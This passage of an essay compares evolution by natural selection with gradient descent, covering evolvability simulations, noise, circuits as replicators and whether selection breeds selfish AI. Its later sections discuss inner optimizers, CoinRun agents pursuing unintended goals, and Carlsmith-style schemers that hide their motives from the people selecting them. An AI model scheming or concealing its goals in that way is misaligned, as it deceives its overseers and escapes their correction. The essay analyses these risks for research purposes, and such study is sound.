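where *F* is fitness and σ² is the variance within the lineage. Mutation adds to this variance in every generation, so the steps get longer. To keep them small enough for the approximation, Grimmer repeatedly follows a random part of the lineage, which is where the noise comes from. Recovering the whole population requires many such lineages, each weighted by its fitness.

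These results leave out much of what makes the genotype–phenotype map important in RNA. They assume that the search tries unlimited changes at each step, so it finds every nearby variant and no longer finds common ones sooner than rare ones. They also assume that small genetic changes have small effects, whereas one mutation can refold a whole RNA molecule. The results are therefore a good reason to expect evolved weights and trained weights to be alike, but a much weaker reason to expect brains and networks to be alike.

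### Where the two searches differ

Gradient descent calculates which way to change every weight, while mutation changes weights at random. The formula that Kucharavy and colleagues use gives a random direction about a 1 in 15 chance of lying within 30 degrees of the gradient when there are three weights, and about a 1 in 10<sup>31</sup> chance when there are 100.

An evolutionary search can still make progress, because a change can reduce the loss without following the gradient exactly. Kucharavy and colleagues trained a network with 9,854 weights to recognize handwritten digits by trying 20 random changes per step, and it passed 60% accuracy after 800 steps. At the start, about half of all random changes improved the network. But if the loss is smooth, the best of 20 small changes to a network of this size should improve it only about 2% as much as a gradient step of the same length. Once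 the network reached its best performance, every random change they tested made it worse.

Guessing has the advantage that it still works where the gradient is zero, as it can be when a mechanism is missing several parts.

A population also carries many variants at once, as the ribozymes did, while ordinary training updates one network. Sexual reproduction adds to this difference, because an animal can inherit two useful mutations that arose in different ancestors. Fruit of Preterition's *Selection As Noisy Channel*, an essay that treats selection as a form of Bayesian updating, leaves sex out because recombination doesn't fit that simple model. Kucharavy and colleagues' proof also excludes algorithms that mix several candidates.

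Finally, the noise in a population comes from drift, while SGD is noisy because different training examples give different gradients. If half of 1,000 individuals carry a variant, chance alone will typically change that share by about 1.6 percentage points per generation, whatever the variant does. For SGD, Kucharavy and colleagues found that batches of 1,024 images produced nearly the same update, while updates from batches of four were most often about 80 degrees apart. The shape of SGD's noise therefore depends on the data, and the noise can fade once the network fits every example, whereas mutations keep arising even in a perfectly adapted population.

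### Can a search reshape its own map?

Selection acts on the genes that control development as well as on the traits that development produces. Over time, it can change *G* and the variants that future mutations will produce. Biologists call the ability to produce useful variants evolvability, and Richard Watson and colleagues have studied how it might improve.

In *Resolving the paradox of evolvability with learning theory* (2016), Kounios, Clune and colleagues simulated organisms with 100 traits. One set of genes gave the traits their starting values, and a slowly evolving network of connections between genes adjusted them during development. Fitness depended on whether certain pairs of traits matched and others differed. This created many local peaks, where any small change reduced fitness even though much fitter combinations existed elsewhere.

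The simulation ran for 1,600 episodes of 5,000 generations. Before each episode, the researchers randomized the starting values but kept the connections, as if the population had drifted before facing the same challenge again. Each episode therefore tended to end on a different peak. Connections that suited many peaks grew stronger, and those that suited only one weakened. The researchers then tested whether such connections helped evolution find the best phenotype. When each gene controlled one trait directly, none of 1,000 attempts found it. With highly evolved connections, all 1,000 did, even though the organisms started out no fitter.

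The evolved network comes close to being an inner optimizer. Its connections came to match the table of constraints that determined fitness, and they guided repeated adjustments to the traits during development. But each organism follows a single path to one body and never compares possible bodies, so the network does not meet Hubinger and colleagues' definition.

In that experiment the challenge stayed the same throughout. Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues (2017), in *How evolution learns to generalise*, tested whether evolution can prepare organisms for environments they have never met. They defined eight target phenotypes, built by combining the same few modules in different ways, and let selection alternate between three of them. They then gave the evolved organisms random starting values to see what development would produce:

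| Conditions during evolution | Phenotypes that development produced |
|---|---|
| Target changes every 2 generations | One compromise, which matched none of the three targets |
| Target changes every 4 million generations | Only the first target |
| Target changes every 40,000 generations | All three targets and, less often, three of the unseen ones |
| Target changes every 20,000 generations, and every connection has a cost | All eight |

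Without a penalty on connections, the organisms first became better at producing both old and unseen targets. Later they kept improving on the old targets but got worse at the unseen ones, much as a network overfits its training data. Penalizing each connection prevented this overfitting, unless the penalty was so high that the organisms learned nothing. Varied environments alone were not enough to produce the whole family, and the result also depended on the eight targets sharing modules.

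### Evolvability and feature learning

A network's kernel, *K*, can also change during training. In some training it stays almost fixed, while in feature learning it changes to suit the data. A 2026 proposal likens selection on existing variation to training with a fixed kernel, and the evolution of development to feature learning.

A network with three weights shows the effect. Its outputs are *ab* and *ac*, and it starts with *a* = 1 and *b* = *c* = 0.1. A small step that raises the first output initially raises the second by only 1% as much. If training then requires both outputs to rise to about 1.7, gradient descent with small steps reaches *b* = *c* = 1 and *a* ≈ 1.7, because increasing *a* raises both outputs. A step that raises one output now raises the other by 25% as much, so training both outputs to rise has made it easier to raise them together.

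According to the proposal, evolution can favour such readiness. Suppose an environment changes every 10,000 generations, and one lineage adapts 500 generations sooner than another after each change. If the faster lineage is 2% fitter during those 500 generations, its advantage averages 0.1% over the full 10,000. In a large enough population, selection could act on a difference this small.

A reader objected that variants usually spread because they are immediately useful, or for some other reason, and rarely because they improve later variation. In a sexual population, recombination can separate a gene that helps to produce good variants from the variants it helped to produce. The reader allowed exceptions, such as genes close together and strong selection in asexual organisms. The proposal's author agreed that selection for evolvability that lowers present fitness is at most an oddity, and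 was more interested in how evolvability can improve without lowering present fitness.

Kounios (2020) accepts the same limit in *The evolution of evolvability*, stating that long-term benefits cannot be the reason these forms of development evolved. In the simulations, new connections spread because they immediately raised fitness, and the ability to find better peaks was a by-product. Similarly, gradient descent strengthened *a* in the three-weight network because this reduced the current loss, and easier learning came with it.

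This could matter for inner optimizers, because changing the target of a system that plans toward a separately stored target redirects all of its behaviour, while a collection of rules might need many separate changes. Tasks whose targets keep changing could therefore lead an outer search toward planners. Neither set of gene-network simulations tested this, because development in them involved no planning.

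### Agents built from smaller replicators

Another 2026 essay, by the evolvability proposal's author, describes a different way for agents to form. So far, an inner optimizer has been a method that an outer search finds because the method does well on a task. In this essay, an agent forms when smaller things that copy themselves, such as genes or cells, come to depend on one another so much that selection begins to act on the whole group.

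The difficulty is that cheats can do well inside a group. Suppose two groups have 100 members each, one with 90 cooperators and the other with 10. Each member leaves one offspring plus twice the share of cooperators in its group, and cooperating costs 0.2 offspring:

| | Cooperators before | Cooperators after |
|---|---|---|
| First group | 90% | 89.3% |
| Second group | 10% | 8.5% |
| Both groups together | 50% | 64.2% |

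Cooperators' share falls within each group but rises in the total population, because the first group grows much faster. If this continued, cheats would eventually take over both groups. A group can prevent this by keeping outsiders out, suppressing cheats and reproducing as a unit. It then becomes an individual, and selection can produce goals that serve the whole group. Some conflict remains between the parts, because some differences in fitness are too small for selection to remove.

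*Evolutionary Connectionism* describes such transitions more formally, as a kind of learning. Relationships between separate organisms become stronger when they fit together well, and later become part of how the new, larger individual develops.

In networks, the replicators would be circuits, groups of weights that work together. There is some evidence that circuits compete. *Selection As Noisy Channel* cites work by Ahuja and co-workers on transformers trained on artificial grammars, in which circuits that generalized poorly lost out as more data arrived. In an experiment by Gibson and colleagues, counting and memorizing replaced each other in a similar way.

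Competition is only the beginning of the process, though. Nobody has shown that circuits copy themselves, suppress cheats or become a unit that reproduces together. Gradient descent adjusts every weight to reduce the same loss, so it is unclear what a circuit could gain by cheating the rest of the network. Fruit of Preterition had not yet settled how the selection picture relates to SGD. For now, the account plausibly explains how organisms became individuals, but it is only a metaphor for what happens in networks.

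### What kind of selection breeds selfishness?

The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks has argued that competition will subject AI systems to natural selection, which tends to produce selfish creatures. He relies on the biologist Richard Lewontin's definition of natural selection, which requires only that individuals vary, some leave more descendants than others, and offspring resemble their parents.

In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich object that dog breeding also meets these three conditions, yet it has produced many meek and obedient animals. They think the important question is who controls reproduction. In the wild, animals that look after themselves leave more offspring, but breeders may keep a dog that bites people from reproducing. Boudry and Friederich regard AI systems as domesticated because people still decide which ones to copy and release. They argue that market competition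 need not change this, since aviation became safer while airlines competed for passengers who cared about safety.

They accept that domesticated systems could still be dangerous, because an army could breed AI systems to be lethal. They also agree with Hendrycks that systems could become dangerous if they copied themselves without human control and competed for computing power. But intelligent systems might plan their own development, which would not be blind selection either.

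This is a good reply to the claim that competition between AI systems must produce selfishness, but it helps less with inner optimizers, which could arise within a single training run. Boudry and Friederich quote Darwin's remark that breeders can act only on "external and visible characters", and training has the same limitation. The CoinRun agents pursued the wrong goal even though nothing had selected them for selfishness and people controlled every copy.

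The same problem affects Boudry and Friederich's answer to the worry that an AI might hide its motives from the people selecting it. They reply that a system would already have to be selfish to do this, so the worry rests on a circular argument. But the schemers Carlsmith describes need not start out selfish, since they could protect themselves merely as a means to some other goal. Boudry and Friederich set aside arguments of this sort because the arguments do not involve natural selection.

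Gradient descent on a single network does not meet Lewontin's conditions, since there is no population and nothing reproduces. Grimmer criticizes using ordinary networks to study evolved minds. Building a submarine teaches us little about fish, even though both move through water. Engineers usually start a network from random weights and choose its learning algorithm, whereas evolution shaped both what animals are born with and how they learn. Grimmer therefore proposes evolving both in simulation, so that the fitness landscape determines how much knowledge is built into a network at the start.

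### Which biological results carry over?

| Biological result | Carries over to gradient descent? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Many genotypes give the same phenotype | Carried over | Many weight settings compute the same function, and low-loss paths often connect separate solutions |
| Random genotypes favour simple phenotypes | Carried over, for common activation functions | Random weights favour simple functions, though this does not reveal which algorithm computes them |
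| Traits respond according to the available variation | Carried over, for small steps | The kernel plays the same part as *G* |
| Common phenotypes take over before rarer, fitter ones appear | Partly | Training often finds functions that are common among random weights, but it does not wait for random mutations |
| Equally fit variants drift | Partly | SGD can move among equally good solutions, but its noise depends on the data and can push it in a particular direction |
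| Large populations become robust to mutation | Partly | SGD can also favour solutions that tolerate small changes, but without competing variants |
| Cryptic variation appears in new environments | Partly | Networks with equal scores can behave differently in new situations, but ordinary training has no population to select from |
| Rewards for simple abilities make complex ones reachable | Partly | Gradient descent also builds on partial solutions, but it can strengthen many parts at once |
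| Varied environments improve evolvability | Partly | Training can change the kernel to suit repeated demands, but no lineages compete |
| Drift makes systems more complex without improving them | Not so far | The evidence comes from molecules, and SGD's drift works differently |
| A small genome forces compact descriptions of a large brain | Not in general | Training sets the weights directly, though weight sharing has part of the effect |
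| Coalitions of replicators become individuals | Not so far | Nobody has shown that circuits reproduce or suppress cheats |
| Blind selection favours selfishness | Not for ordinary training | The network does not control its own reproduction, though it may still acquire an unintended goal |
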